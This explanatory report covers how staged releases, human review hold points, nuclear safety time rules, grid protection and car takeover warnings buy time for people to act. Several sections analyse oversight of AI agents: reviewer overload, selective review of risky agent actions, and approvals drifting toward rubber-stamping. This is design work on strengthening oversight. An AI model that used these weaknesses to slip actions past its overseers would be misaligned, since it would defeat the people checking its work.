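Suppose a change is released to 1, 5, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent of computers, and it causes a fault that appears 60 hours after a computer receives it. If the stages are a day apart, 20 per cent of computers have the change when the first ones fail. If the stages are 12 hours apart, all of them have it (both figures are calculated from these assumptions).

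Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering websites and other online content, had a fault of this kind on 29 October 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that a faulty configuration passed every health check and spread worldwide through a staged release because the failure was delayed. The faulty configuration also replaced the copy Microsoft had saved as its last known good configuration. InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours.

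Pausing a release can also undo the staging if the updates later resume all at once. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a plan to make paused updates resume in stages, after an incident in which they could restart across many network gateways at once. A new skill for a single robot can't be released to 1 per cent of machines first, so *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes running the new version in a simulator alongside the robot.

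### Relaxing after a run of good releases

The clearest evidence that success can weaken these safeguards comes from Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company. In 2022 it was upgrading its core network in seven phases and had rated the work high risk. After the first five phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm downgraded the sixth to low risk, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). Staff no longer had to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from senior managers or give it extra scrutiny.

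On 8 July, staff deleted a filter that limited the routing information reaching the core routers. The routers crashed within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service. The outage lasted about 26 hours, and it took staff around 14 hours to find the cause.

Five successes are weak evidence, because even if each phase had an independent 45 per cent chance of failing, all five would succeed about one time in twenty (derived). The phases also involved different changes, so the first five successes were little evidence of whether deleting the filter was safe.

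CrowdStrike similarly released four updates without trouble between March and April 2024, and its review lists those successes among the reasons for sending out the July update, which was of the same type. But the earlier updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so they never made the software read it and would have succeeded with or without the fault.

People can also bypass a safeguard that is working. On 9 October 2025, Azure Front Door's protection system blocked a faulty configuration, but a manual override let it through. Microsoft estimates that this affected the availability of about 6 per cent of the service in Europe and 16 per cent in Africa.

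These cases show weaker checks or an override, but none shows a team shortening the wait between stages. They also come from failure investigations, which leave out the times when a team relaxed and nothing went wrong. No published study appears to have measured how often teams shorten their waits after a run of good releases, or how many more faults get through when they do.

One remedy is to match the precautions to the damage a change could do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that modify themselves. Each update gets a risk level before testing, and that level determines the size and length of its trial and who has to approve it. A change of wording might need only a short trial, while a change to how the agent carries out long tasks would need more. Under a rule like this, Rogers would have had to test deleting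 the filter in a laboratory, however well the earlier phases had gone.

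## When do hold points overload the people who staff them?

Hold points overload reviewers when items arrive faster than people can check them, but long delays start well before that. If a reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time, items can wait an hour on average, even though each takes only six minutes to check. Most useful remedies reduce the number of items that reach the reviewer.

### One item's time is another's delay

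In principle, a reviewer at a hold point can think about a step for as long as they like. But other items are waiting behind it, and the time spent on one comes out of the time available for the rest. If items arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, standard queueing theory gives the average delay between an item's arrival and the decision:

Average delay = 1 ÷ (items handled per hour − items arriving per hour)

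A reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each item can handle 12 an hour. If 9 arrive each hour, the average delay is 20 minutes. If the reviewer is more careful and spends 6 minutes on each, they can handle only 10 an hour, and the average delay rises by 40 minutes to an hour.

If 13 items arrive each hour and the reviewer handles 12, the queue grows without end. After 40 working hours, at least 40 items are waiting on average, and a new one will take more than three hours. (All these figures are derived.)

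Some delays are also much longer than the average. By the same theory, 22 per cent of items take more than half an hour when the average is 20 minutes, and 61 per cent do when the average is an hour. Besanson (2026) points out in *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, that a stable queue can still fail because the answer may come after the action can no longer be undone. The design treats such an action as denied. Denial is sensible when doing nothing is safe, but not when the action would have stopped an attack. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise warns that a hold point without exceptions can be unsafe when delay does more harm than a mistake.

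### How much checking is worthwhile

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that reviews drafts written by AI. The reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and decides how long to check it. The first minutes of checking remove the most risk. There is a level of risk below which checking isn't worth the delay it causes:

Lowest risk worth checking = congestion cost ÷ (review skill × cost of a missed error)

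The congestion cost is the harm an extra hour of review does by delaying everything else in the queue. Review skill is how quickly checking removes risk. The reviewer lets drafts below the risk threshold through unchecked and checks riskier ones until their remaining risk falls to the threshold.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, the threshold is 11 per cent. When they make risky drafts more common, the extra checking lengthens the queue, the congestion cost triples, and the threshold rises to 33 per cent. A draft with a 50 per cent chance of containing an error then gets 13 minutes of checking instead of 46 (derived).

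So the reviewer checks each risky draft less when there are more of them, even though this reviewer never gets tired or careless. Approving drafts out of habit would make the problem worse. Telling reviewers to be more careful without shortening the queue is likely to lengthen delays, and may not make the reviews more careful.

### Why faster AI can lengthen the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo also compared AI-assisted work with work that people do alone. In their example, a person takes an hour on average to do a task unaided. With AI, checking the draft takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of tasks contain an error that the reviewer misses. Correcting one takes another 2 hours 20 minutes on average (derived). The overall average with AI is 51 minutes, which is faster, but the occasional long repair holds up everything behind it:

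Average wait before work starts = (share of time busy ÷ share of time free) × ((1 + variability) ÷ 2) × average task time

Variability here is the variance of the task time divided by the square of the average task time. It is 0.10 when people work alone and 1.25 when they work with AI. The table shows the results in minutes, calculated from this formula. Total time is the wait plus the task time.

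| Tasks arriving per ten hours | Wait, people alone | Wait, with AI | Total time, people alone | Total time, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 20 | 74 | 71 |
| 5 | 33 | 42 | 93 | 93 |
| 7 | 77 | 84 | 137 | 135 |
| 9 | 297 | 187 | 357 | 238 |

The wait is longer with AI when fewer than about 7.6 tasks arrive every ten hours. Above that rate, people working without AI are so close to their limit that the nine minutes AI saves per task matter more than the variability.

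Bartolucci and Vivo emphasise the wait, but the total time also matters, and in this example AI never adds more than about a minute to it. AI would seriously slow the work only if repairs were rarer and much longer. If the average time per task stayed at 51 minutes but the variability rose to 3, the total time at five tasks per ten hours would be 126 minutes instead of 93 (derived).

AI can also help an overloaded team keep up. At 11 tasks per ten hours, people working without AI fall behind, but the queue becomes stable if at least 61 per cent of the tasks go through AI. Above about 11.8 tasks per ten hours, even using AI for everything isn't enough. Both figures are derived from Bartolucci and Vivo's formula. Whether AI helps depends on the total human time per task, including repairs, so a company that measures only how fast the AI produces drafts could easily misjudge the benefit.

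### When more reviewers stop being enough

A second reviewer helps a lot at first. In the earlier example, where each item takes 6 minutes and 9 arrive an hour, two people sharing the queue would cut the average delay from an hour to about 7.5 minutes (derived). But if the work keeps growing by a percentage each year, adding the same number of reviewers each year eventually falls behind.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting easier. Reviewers can keep up as long as:

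Number of submissions × review time per submission ≤ total review time available

Suppose that reviews take up 30 per cent of the available time today, submissions grow by 18.5 per cent a year, and the time needed to review each one grows by 25 per cent a year. Suppose also that the office adds 15 per cent of its original capacity each year. The total work then grows by 48 per cent a year and exceeds capacity after a little over four years. The four-year figure is calculated from the midpoints of ranges that Naito assumed.

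Naito ran the calculation for 100,000 random combinations from those ranges. When the office only added capacity, the median first year of overload was year 5. Limiting submissions per person and adding a hurdle for unusually long or complex ones delayed the median to year 8. In most combinations, this gain disappeared if applicants learned to get around the complexity rule within about six years.

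Nobody has measured most of these growth rates, so the dates shouldn't be read as forecasts. The difference between the remedies is more reliable. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Limiting submissions slows the growth. When Naito assumed that the review time per submission stayed constant, the limits prevented overload throughout the 30-year simulation.

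### What happened at measured checkpoints

In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested an AI agent that builds engineering simulations, such as a model of a beam under load, and pauses for an engineer's review. Across 18 runs, the agent stopped at 134 checkpoints. The engineer approved the work at 107 of them (79.9 per cent) and corrected it at the other 27.

However, the "engineer" was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was more capable than the one doing the work, so the approval rate isn't evidence of how human reviewers behave. The study also didn't measure how long a person would have taken. If a person had staffed the checkpoints with an average delay of 20 minutes, each run would have spent about two and a half hours waiting (derived from the average of 7.4 checkpoints per run).

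All 27 corrections concerned what the engineer wanted the model to represent, such as the direction of a load or the shape in a drawing, rather than the software. The number of corrections varied by problem, from none in three runs of one problem to three or four in every run of another. These results suggest placing hold points where the agent has to interpret a request, and using fewer of them for familiar kinds of problem. However, a stress result with the wrong sign still got through the review.

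*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed public projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and review one another's changes. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that these projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen to about 14 per cent, roughly the same as for changes written by people. More AI-written code evidently didn't force these projects to give up on review.

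It is less clear how independent that review was. For 40.1 per cent of AI-written changes, only the developer who had asked the AI to write the code examined it. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The records also can't show how carefully anyone read the code.

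### Holding fewer actions

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to hold only actions that are irreversible or could do a lot of harm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping human review for these actions.

Holding fewer actions can be safer than holding all of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the review of 125 actions proposed by an AI coding agent, 83 of which were dangerous. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and only actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer. Turan assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of actions, then becomes less reliable with each additional one. The table shows the results.

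| Items before reliability falls | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The low-scoring actions included some dangerous ones, but skipping them left the reviewer more reliable for the rest. This result depends on a loss of reliability that Turan assumed and didn't measure in people. The actions were also deliberately difficult to judge, so the high failure rates are a poor guide to everyday work. Selective review does have some experimental support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 experiment in which sending only selected cases to people detected about 15 per cent more bad actions than blanket oversight did, at the same false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

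Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate can fill a reviewer's queue when nearly all actions are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. A filter that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others sends the reviewer about 110 actions, about 100 of them harmless. At 5 minutes each, reviewing all 110 takes more than nine hours (derived).

The actions that remain after filtering may also be harder to judge. If a filter cuts arrivals from 13 an hour to 5.2 and each action still takes 5 minutes to review, the average delay is about 9 minutes. If each remaining action takes 10 minutes, the average delay is 75 minutes (both delays derived). A manager who sets staffing by the number of actions alone could overload the reviewer again.

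### Authorising actions in advance

Some actions can't wait for even a short queue. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes that a person authorise a limited set of fast, reversible actions in advance. For example, a security program could block a suspicious internet address immediately, provided the block expires by itself. People can stop the program at any time and check a sample of its actions afterwards. Any other action goes to the reviewer, and the program isn't allowed to take it if it can't wait for review.

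This gives people days or weeks to think about a type of action instead of minutes for each case. But they have to decide without knowing the details of the case.

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much freedom a program should have:

- how much harm a mistake would do
- how quickly somebody could undo it
- whether there is time for a competent review
- whether an independent check exists, such as an automatic test
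- whether an attacker could influence the information the program acts on

Under these criteria, a program could scan code for flaws in an isolated system without asking anyone, but would need approval to run a test attack on a live system. A human must always decide on changes to the authorised set.

Ghanem predicts that, when there are many actions, checking a sample of them catches more mistakes than approving each one, but reports no experiment that tests this. Sampling finds a mistake only after the action has happened, so it is a poor substitute for approval when nobody can undo the damage.

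### Slowing the source

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation can make its agents wait longer between actions, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. The hold point then works with a rate limiter, which keeps the queue short much as it does for a server.

An organisation can easily slow down its own agents but has less control over outsiders. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv responded to its own growing workload by limiting each person to two submissions a month.

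A cap on reviewers' hours protects them but doesn't shorten the queue. Naito proves that if admitted work keeps exceeding the cap, the backlog grows without limit. The institution also has to restrict the work it admits.

The next table applies the remedies to the overloaded reviewer, who handles 12 items an hour while 13 arrive. The delays are calculated using invented shares.

| Remedy | Items reaching review per hour | Average delay | Main disadvantage |
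|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | Grows without end | The reviewer never catches up |
| Hold only the 40% that are irreversible or high-impact | 5.2 | 9 minutes | Nobody checks the other 7.8 items |
| Authorise 4 an hour in advance and check a tenth of them afterwards | 9.4 | 23 minutes | Mistakes among those 4 take effect before anyone sees them |
| Slow the source to 9 an hour | 9 | 20 minutes | Less work gets done |
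| Add a second reviewer | 13 | 7 minutes | Another salary |

Holding fewer actions is the best first remedy if people can reliably tell which actions are irreversible. If they can't, slowing the source is safer because a person still checks everything. Slowing the source is also a useful backup for the other remedies, since it can start automatically when the queue gets too long.

### Should human code review end?

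Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review is no longer worth the delay for most software changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on reviews, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. An AI reviewer can immediately examine the change alongside the rest of the code and its history, and run the tests.

Monperrus thinks the worst combination is having AI write code and people approve all of it. The faster the AI writes, the longer the review queue, and reviewers under pressure approve whatever looks right. As AI review improves, people have fewer errors left to find, but their time costs as much as before. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The paper draws on existing studies and contains no new experiment.

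The main objection is that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors that an AI writer makes. Ghanem, who wasn't replying to Monperrus, explains why this matters. Suppose that 10 per cent of changes contain a flaw and the reviewer misses 20 per cent of flaws in general. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 2 per cent of changes have a flaw that nobody catches. If the reviewer misses half of the flaws that this particular writer produces, the figure is 5 per cent. (The percentages are invented.)

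Monperrus acknowledges this risk and suggests using several different models. The evidence Ghanem collects suggests that this helps but doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, from a paper Monperrus co-wrote, a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining five versions gave less than half the improvement that fully independent versions would have given. Automatic tests and formal proofs don't share a model's blind spots, but they can't detect whether somebody asked for the wrong thing.

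Ghanem and Monperrus disagree less about everyday practice than this suggests. Ghanem would also let AI merge code that has no security role, if it passes automatic tests and a review by a sufficiently different model and is easy to reverse. Changes to login or encryption code would still need a person's approval. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, since a day's wait for approval is worthwhile when a mistake could expose every user's account, but makes little sense when a mistake takes minutes to undo.

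## How is time bought in power plants and grids, which cannot be paused?

Engineers gain time in power plants and grids through automatic protection, spare capacity and reduced load. Nuclear designers aim to give operators at least half an hour before they have to act. On an overloaded power line, reducing the flow early can extend the time to respond from six minutes to fifteen, although some customers may lose power.

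### What continues during a pause

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down because radioactive material in it is still decaying, so the plant has to keep cooling it. In a power grid, when a transmission line switches off, the current it carried moves at once to the remaining lines.

On 8 September 2011, a major power line into the San Diego area disconnected at 3:27 p.m., and within the same minute the flow on the other main route rose from 1,287 to 2,407 megawatts, according to the timeline in *Power Grid Vulnerability to Geographically Correlated Failures* (2012). That route disconnected at 3:38, and more than 2.7 million people lost power. Halting the grid the way an exchange halts trading would have meant cutting power to everyone, which the operators were trying to avoid.

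Designers can, however, build a delay into the protective equipment. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 hertz, and generators eventually disconnect to prevent damage. In Texas, they disconnect after nine minutes below 59.4 hertz. During the winter storm of February 2021, the frequency spent four minutes below that level while operators were ordering power cuts, according to the historian Julie Cohn. That left operators five minutes (derived) before generators would have disconnected.

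### The 30-minute rule

Under the 30-minute rule, a nuclear plant's automatic systems have to keep it safe for about half an hour without help from the operators. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains the rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors. If a fault could do harm in less than half an hour, the safety system should start by itself.

ONR reasons that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms before they understand the situation. Its 30-minute rule therefore requires designers to install systems large enough that nobody has to act during that period. ONR says the figure doesn't come from an analysis of how long operators take, since that depends on the event and the plant.

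A designer can't count on a fast crew, even if the crew usually is fast:

Earliest time an action counts as finished = the longer of 30 minutes and the crew's thinking time + time to carry out the action

Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to understand a leak and plan a response, then 8 minutes to start a backup water supply. They would probably finish after 20 minutes, but the backup counts in the safety case only from minute 38. If the reactor needs 10 tonnes of cooling water a minute, the automatic system has to hold at least 380 tonnes to give the crew that time. If the crew's thinking time were 40 minutes, the system would have to hold 480 tonnes. All these figures are invented or derived.

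Half an hour is generous for simple problems. In the earlier example, with a median response of five minutes and a sigma of 0.6, more than 99.8 per cent of responses would finish within 30 minutes. With the same median and the widest spread, a sigma of 1.09, one in twenty would be late. For a harder problem with a median of 15 minutes and a sigma of 0.6, about one in eight would be late (all derived). ONR therefore also expects an analysis of each task and doesn't treat the 30 minutes as proof that people can complete it.

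ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the plant alerts the operators, whereas the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from when the fault begins. If the alarm came five minutes after the fault, operators would have the full 30 minutes under ONR's rule and 25 under the European one (derived). The count doesn't restart when new information arrives later in the emergency.

### Exceptions and early action

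ONR allows less time when a task is simple and the person is already doing it. A crane driver who hears an alarm can just stop the crane. There are few possible faults, the driver can see what has happened, and the right action is always the same. At a chemical plant on a nuclear site, the response may be to make the equipment safe and leave, which can also take less than half an hour.

Older plants may depend on staff acting faster if their owners can show why automation isn't reasonably practicable. The owners must also show that the alarm is obvious, the action is simple, staff practise it regularly, and the time available includes some margin for uncertainty.

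The rule doesn't apply to accidents more severe than the plant was designed to withstand. For these, analysts use realistic estimates of response times, but ONR advises considerable caution because operators have experienced such accidents only in exercises and on simulators with limited models.

Sending somebody to another part of the plant takes longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes for such actions as an example, compared with 30 in the control room. ONR, which has no 60-minute rule, expects designers to allow at least 30 minutes for the control room to diagnose the problem, then add the time for communication, travel and the work itself.

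During the first half hour, operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, and may repair or replace one that has failed. But they shouldn't be able to turn off or weaken a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. This seems sensible, because it allows a quick and correct response while blocking the most dangerous kind of early mistake.

### Time tests in the United States

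US regulators considered a general time limit for manual actions but never adopted one. NRC's *Item B-17* traces the idea to 1978, when many reactors relied on operators for urgent tasks. In a 1982 estimate, NRC staff assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail once in 100 just after an emergency begins and once in 1,000 when they are under less stress. On those assumptions, giving operators more time cuts their failure rate to a tenth, but they still fail ten times as often as automatic controls.

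The staff estimated that new criteria and equipment would cost $72 million for 143 plants, or about $500,000 each (derived). They gave the issue medium priority and warned that a more detailed analysis could change the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100.

Meanwhile, the American Nuclear Society was drafting a standard with two time tests. The first gave operators a period after the alarm during which automatic systems had to do any urgent work, with longer periods for rarer and more serious events. The second allowed at least 45 seconds for each manipulation, such as opening a valve, so six would need at least four and a half minutes (derived). If the plant couldn't provide enough time for both, the designer had to automate the action. According to a report published by the NRC, the drafters knew they lacked adequate data but thought designers needed guidance anyway.

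Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, collected some of the missing data by watching 24 groups of operators from three power companies work through ten emergencies in a simulated control room. The operators mostly responded within the times the draft allowed, which supported the length of those allowances. The data gave less support for allowing more time in more serious events, because operators didn't take systematically longer in them.

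Operators also left out required steps more than 5 per cent of the time, although the data on this were limited. That isn't the same measure as the 1 per cent failure rate NRC assumed, but it suggests that NRC's figure may have been too low.

In 1995 NRC staff proposed to settle the issue by endorsing the 1994 edition of the standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The agency's advisory committee recalls in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) that it opposed this because it couldn't review the technical basis for the standard's times. NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, concluding that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had addressed the concern.

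The NRC still used the 1984 edition to judge individual changes. The owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey had changed the procedure for switching the emergency cooling to a new water source after a small leak. The change left operators 11.3 minutes to make the switch. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that the owner lacked adequate evidence that crews could do this if a particular valve failed to close. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so nobody had timed a crew dealing with it.

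The standard's purpose has since widened. The American Nuclear Society's (ANS) *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) helped designers decide which actions people could perform and which had to be automated. *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how to calculate, check and track the time for each action. ANS reaffirmed this edition in October 2024, so it is still current.

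### An overloaded power line

An overloaded line heats up gradually, which gives people some time before it sags or has to disconnect. The following illustrative example uses the heating equation from *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* by Anghel, Werley and Motter, who assume that the line loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air.

Heating is proportional to the square of the current. If the line carried a constant flow for long enough, its temperature would settle at:

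Final temperature rise ÷ permitted rise = (flow ÷ rated flow)²

The line starts at 80 per cent of its rated flow, so it has used 64 per cent of its permitted temperature rise. Another line then fails, and the flow jumps to 120 per cent, which would eventually take the temperature rise to 144 per cent of the permitted level. The thermal time constant is 10 minutes, meaning that the line covers about 63 per cent of the remaining distance to its final temperature every 10 minutes. The time until it reaches the limit is:

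Time to limit = 10 minutes × ln((1.44 − 0.64) ÷ (1.44 − 1)) = 6.0 minutes

If an automatic system immediately cuts the flow to 105 per cent, the final rise is only 110 per cent of the permitted level, and the line takes 15.1 minutes to reach its limit, about nine minutes longer than without the cut. The table also gives the chance that an operator would act in time, again assuming a median response of five minutes and a sigma of 0.6. All the results are derived.

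| Automatic cut | Time until the line reaches its limit | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 minutes | 62% |
| To 110%, at once | 10.0 minutes | 88% |
| To 105%, at once | 15.1 minutes | 97% |
| To 105%, after 3 minutes | 12.1 minutes | 93% |
| To 105%, after 5 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 82% |
| To 100% or less, at once | Never reaches it | No deadline |

The cut has to come early because the line heats fastest at the beginning. Waiting five minutes loses more than two-thirds of the extra time the cut could have provided.

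On a line rated at 1,000 megawatts, cutting the load from 120 to 105 per cent means removing 150 megawatts. Operators can do this by disconnecting customers or by running a more expensive power station on the other side of the bottleneck. Removing another 50 megawatts would bring the line down to its rating and eliminate the deadline, which would often be better than leaving someone 15 minutes to find a solution.

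The weather can matter as much as the cut. Under the cooling formula Anghel and colleagues use, doubling the wind speed would extend the original six minutes to about 24 (derived) without any cut. An operator who relied on the wind would lose that extra time when it dropped.

Anghel and colleagues also simulated what happens if nobody acts. Their grid had 133 lines and supplied about 2,000 megawatts to local customers. They removed four major lines, which overloaded four others by 8 to 20 per cent. The first overloaded line disconnected after 3.6 hours, and the failures then spread until customers using 974 megawatts lost power.

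| Response | Power lost by customers | Length of outage | Energy not supplied (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 974 MW | 21.3 hours | About 20,700 MWh |
| Disconnect some customers at once | 108 MW | 25 hours | 2,700 MWh |
| Disconnect customers and adjust generators | 73 MW | 25 hours | About 1,800 MWh |

The simulated operators already had hours to respond, compared with six minutes in the illustrative example. They didn't need to disconnect anyone to get time to think, so an automatic power cut in the first minute would have caused outages earlier than necessary. Whether cutting power to gain time is worthwhile depends heavily on how fast the particular lines heat up.

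### When to act in a cascade

Large blackouts often start slowly and then speed up. Henneaux (2016) describes a slow phase, in which hot lines make further failures more likely, followed by an electrical instability that causes many failures in quick succession. People have most of their chance to intervene during the slow phase. Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen, in *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena*, likewise argue that the roles of operators and automatic systems depend on how fast failures spread.

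Acting as early as possible isn't always best, though. *Power Grid Vulnerability to Geographically Correlated Failures* tested the timing on a model of the western US grid built from real data on its lines and power stations. The simulation began with many lines near San Diego failing at once, a worst case rather than the 2011 blackout. In each round, the program recalculated the flows and removed overloaded lines. The researchers tried a single intervention in different rounds, disconnecting just enough demand to stop the cascade.

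| Round in which control acted | Share of original demand still served |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 50 | 36% |
| No intervention (cascade ended in round 74) | 34% |

Acting in the first round was worse than doing nothing. A likely reason is that the intervention had to cut the output of all connected generators by the same proportion. While most of the grid was still connected, a local problem could force cuts over a wide area. After a few rounds, the failures had probably split the grid into separate parts, so the cuts could be more selective. A control system that could adjust each generator separately might do much better in the first round.

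The rounds have no fixed length in minutes, so an operator can't tell from the result how long to wait. The researchers suggest running the simulation as soon as a failure happens and acting when the cascade reaches the best round. This would require accurate data and a simulation that runs faster than the cascade. The researchers were still working on a version that could cope with errors and delays.

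Acting early can also disconnect customers unnecessarily, because some failures stop by themselves. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) grouped 10,942 automatic line outages from a utility's records into 6,687 cascades, 84 per cent of which ended after the first round. If an automatic system had disconnected customers after every initial failure, most of those cuts might have been unnecessary. The share could be lower, because the records can't show how many cascades ended early because an operator stepped in.

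### How much a slow operator matters

*Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (Schläpfer, Kessler and Kröger, 2012) is one of the few studies to include simulated operators in a model of a spreading failure. Its test grid had 120 lines and 96 generators. When a line became overloaded, the operator took a set time to respond, then adjusted the generators or disconnected some customers. The simulation covered many years of operation with demand 37 per cent above its usual level.

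When the response slowed from 15 to 30 minutes, the energy that customers lost because the grid split apart rose by about 26 per cent. An operator who took five hours still reduced this loss by about 30 per cent. The second result is probably too favourable, because the model ignores heating. Each simulated line disconnects only when its flow reaches a randomly chosen level between 100 and 140 per cent of its rating. So a line loaded to 110 per cent could stay in service for hours in the model, whereas the line in the illustrative example would last ten minutes.

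Schläpfer and colleagues also modelled the Swiss high-voltage grid. With a 15-minute response, operators prevented a large share of the blackouts above 200 megawatts but had less effect on small ones. Large blackouts usually result from a series of line failures, which gives operators several chances to intervene, while a small one may be over before anyone can respond.

Delay has a different effect once the power is already off. Bessani and colleagues modelled a grid with 13 branches, where operators restore supply after a failure, and varied the average response time from zero to 60 minutes. The average customer's outage time rose from 57 to 68 minutes a year, or 19 per cent. Each extra minute of response time added about 11 seconds a year (derived), with no sudden jump. The researchers think the increase was steady because their grid was small and its failures were too far apart in time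 to overlap. In a larger grid, a second failure could occur while the operator was still working on the first.

### Letting automation act

If a program can choose a good response within seconds, letting it act may be better than gaining time for a person to respond. In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) tested such a program, trained with reinforcement learning. In past outage records, rounds of failures are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart. After each round, the program could disconnect one line or do nothing. Disconnecting a line can steer power away from other lines that are close to failing.

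A person might struggle to work out the right line in that gap. If the median decision took 15 minutes, with a sigma of 0.6, an operator would finish within 10 minutes in only a quarter of cases and within 20 minutes in about two-thirds (derived).

The researchers trained the program on simulated failures and tested it on 1,000 random cascades in each of two standard model grids. In the larger grid, which has 118 connection points, the program clearly reduced the number of rounds and failed lines. Its most common action was to do nothing, which is reassuring because many real cascades stop by themselves.

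But the program only slightly reduced the power that customers lost, which matters most to them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how they scored it. In their formula, one failed line counted about as much as disconnecting every remaining customer (derived). The program could also only disconnect lines, so it could not adjust a power station or make a small, early cut in demand.

The study didn't compare the program with a human operator or with a simple automatic cut that gives the operator more time. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking each proposed action in a fast simulation before carrying it out. The check would use some of the time between failures, but it could catch a harmful choice without waiting for a person.

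## Do people use the extra time they are given?

Drivers who get a longer warning take longer to act, but the delay uses up only about a quarter of the extra time. People who review the actions of AI agents may lose more of the benefit, because they tend to approve more and comment less as the months pass. Most experiments last a single session, so they can't show how much of the extra time would remain after years of use.

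### How a car hands over control

Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film until the car meets a situation it can't handle, such as a crash blocking its lane. The car then sounds a warning, may start to slow down, and gives the driver a set time to take control before it reaches the obstacle. Researchers call this period the time budget and most often set it at 7 seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds.

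The takeover time runs from the warning until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. Whatever is left is the buffer, in which the driver has to complete the manoeuvre:

Buffer = time budget − takeover time

The time budget is roughly the available time. The required time is longer than the takeover time, because it also includes the manoeuvre.

Slowing down can matter more than warning early. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour reaches an obstacle 194 metres away in 7 seconds. If it slows by 1 metre per second every second from the moment of the warning, it takes 8.2 seconds. If it brakes twice as hard, it stops just before the obstacle, and the driver has no deadline. All these figures are derived.

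### What drivers do with a longer warning

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard figures, drawn from 520 average takeover times in 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a long tail of slow responses. Individual drivers vary even more, because each of the 520 times is an average for a group of drivers. Liang and colleagues rely on the same figures in their 2026 review of 100 articles.

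The 19.79 seconds came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They still had about 40 seconds left when they took over, so this extreme value is due more to the length of the warning than to slow drivers.

When Zhang's team compared conditions within the same study, a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds to the takeover time on average. *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, by McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, estimates that for budgets between 3 and 30 seconds, each extra second of warning lengthens the takeover time by 0.27 seconds, which leaves the driver 0.73 seconds more to spare. Extending a 7-second warning to 10 seconds would therefore make the average driver take over about 0.8 seconds later, with about 2.2 seconds more to spare (derived). This relationship may not hold for very short warnings. *Predicting Driver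 Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) suggests that these trigger a reflex, which a little more time doesn't slow.

McDonald's team found that short warnings led to more crashes, harder braking and less steady steering, so drivers with more time probably use some of it to look around and choose a manoeuvre before they act. But they may also use it to finish what they were doing. In one experiment with two-stage warnings, drivers gave more attention to their other task when the stages were 9 seconds apart than when they were 7 seconds apart.

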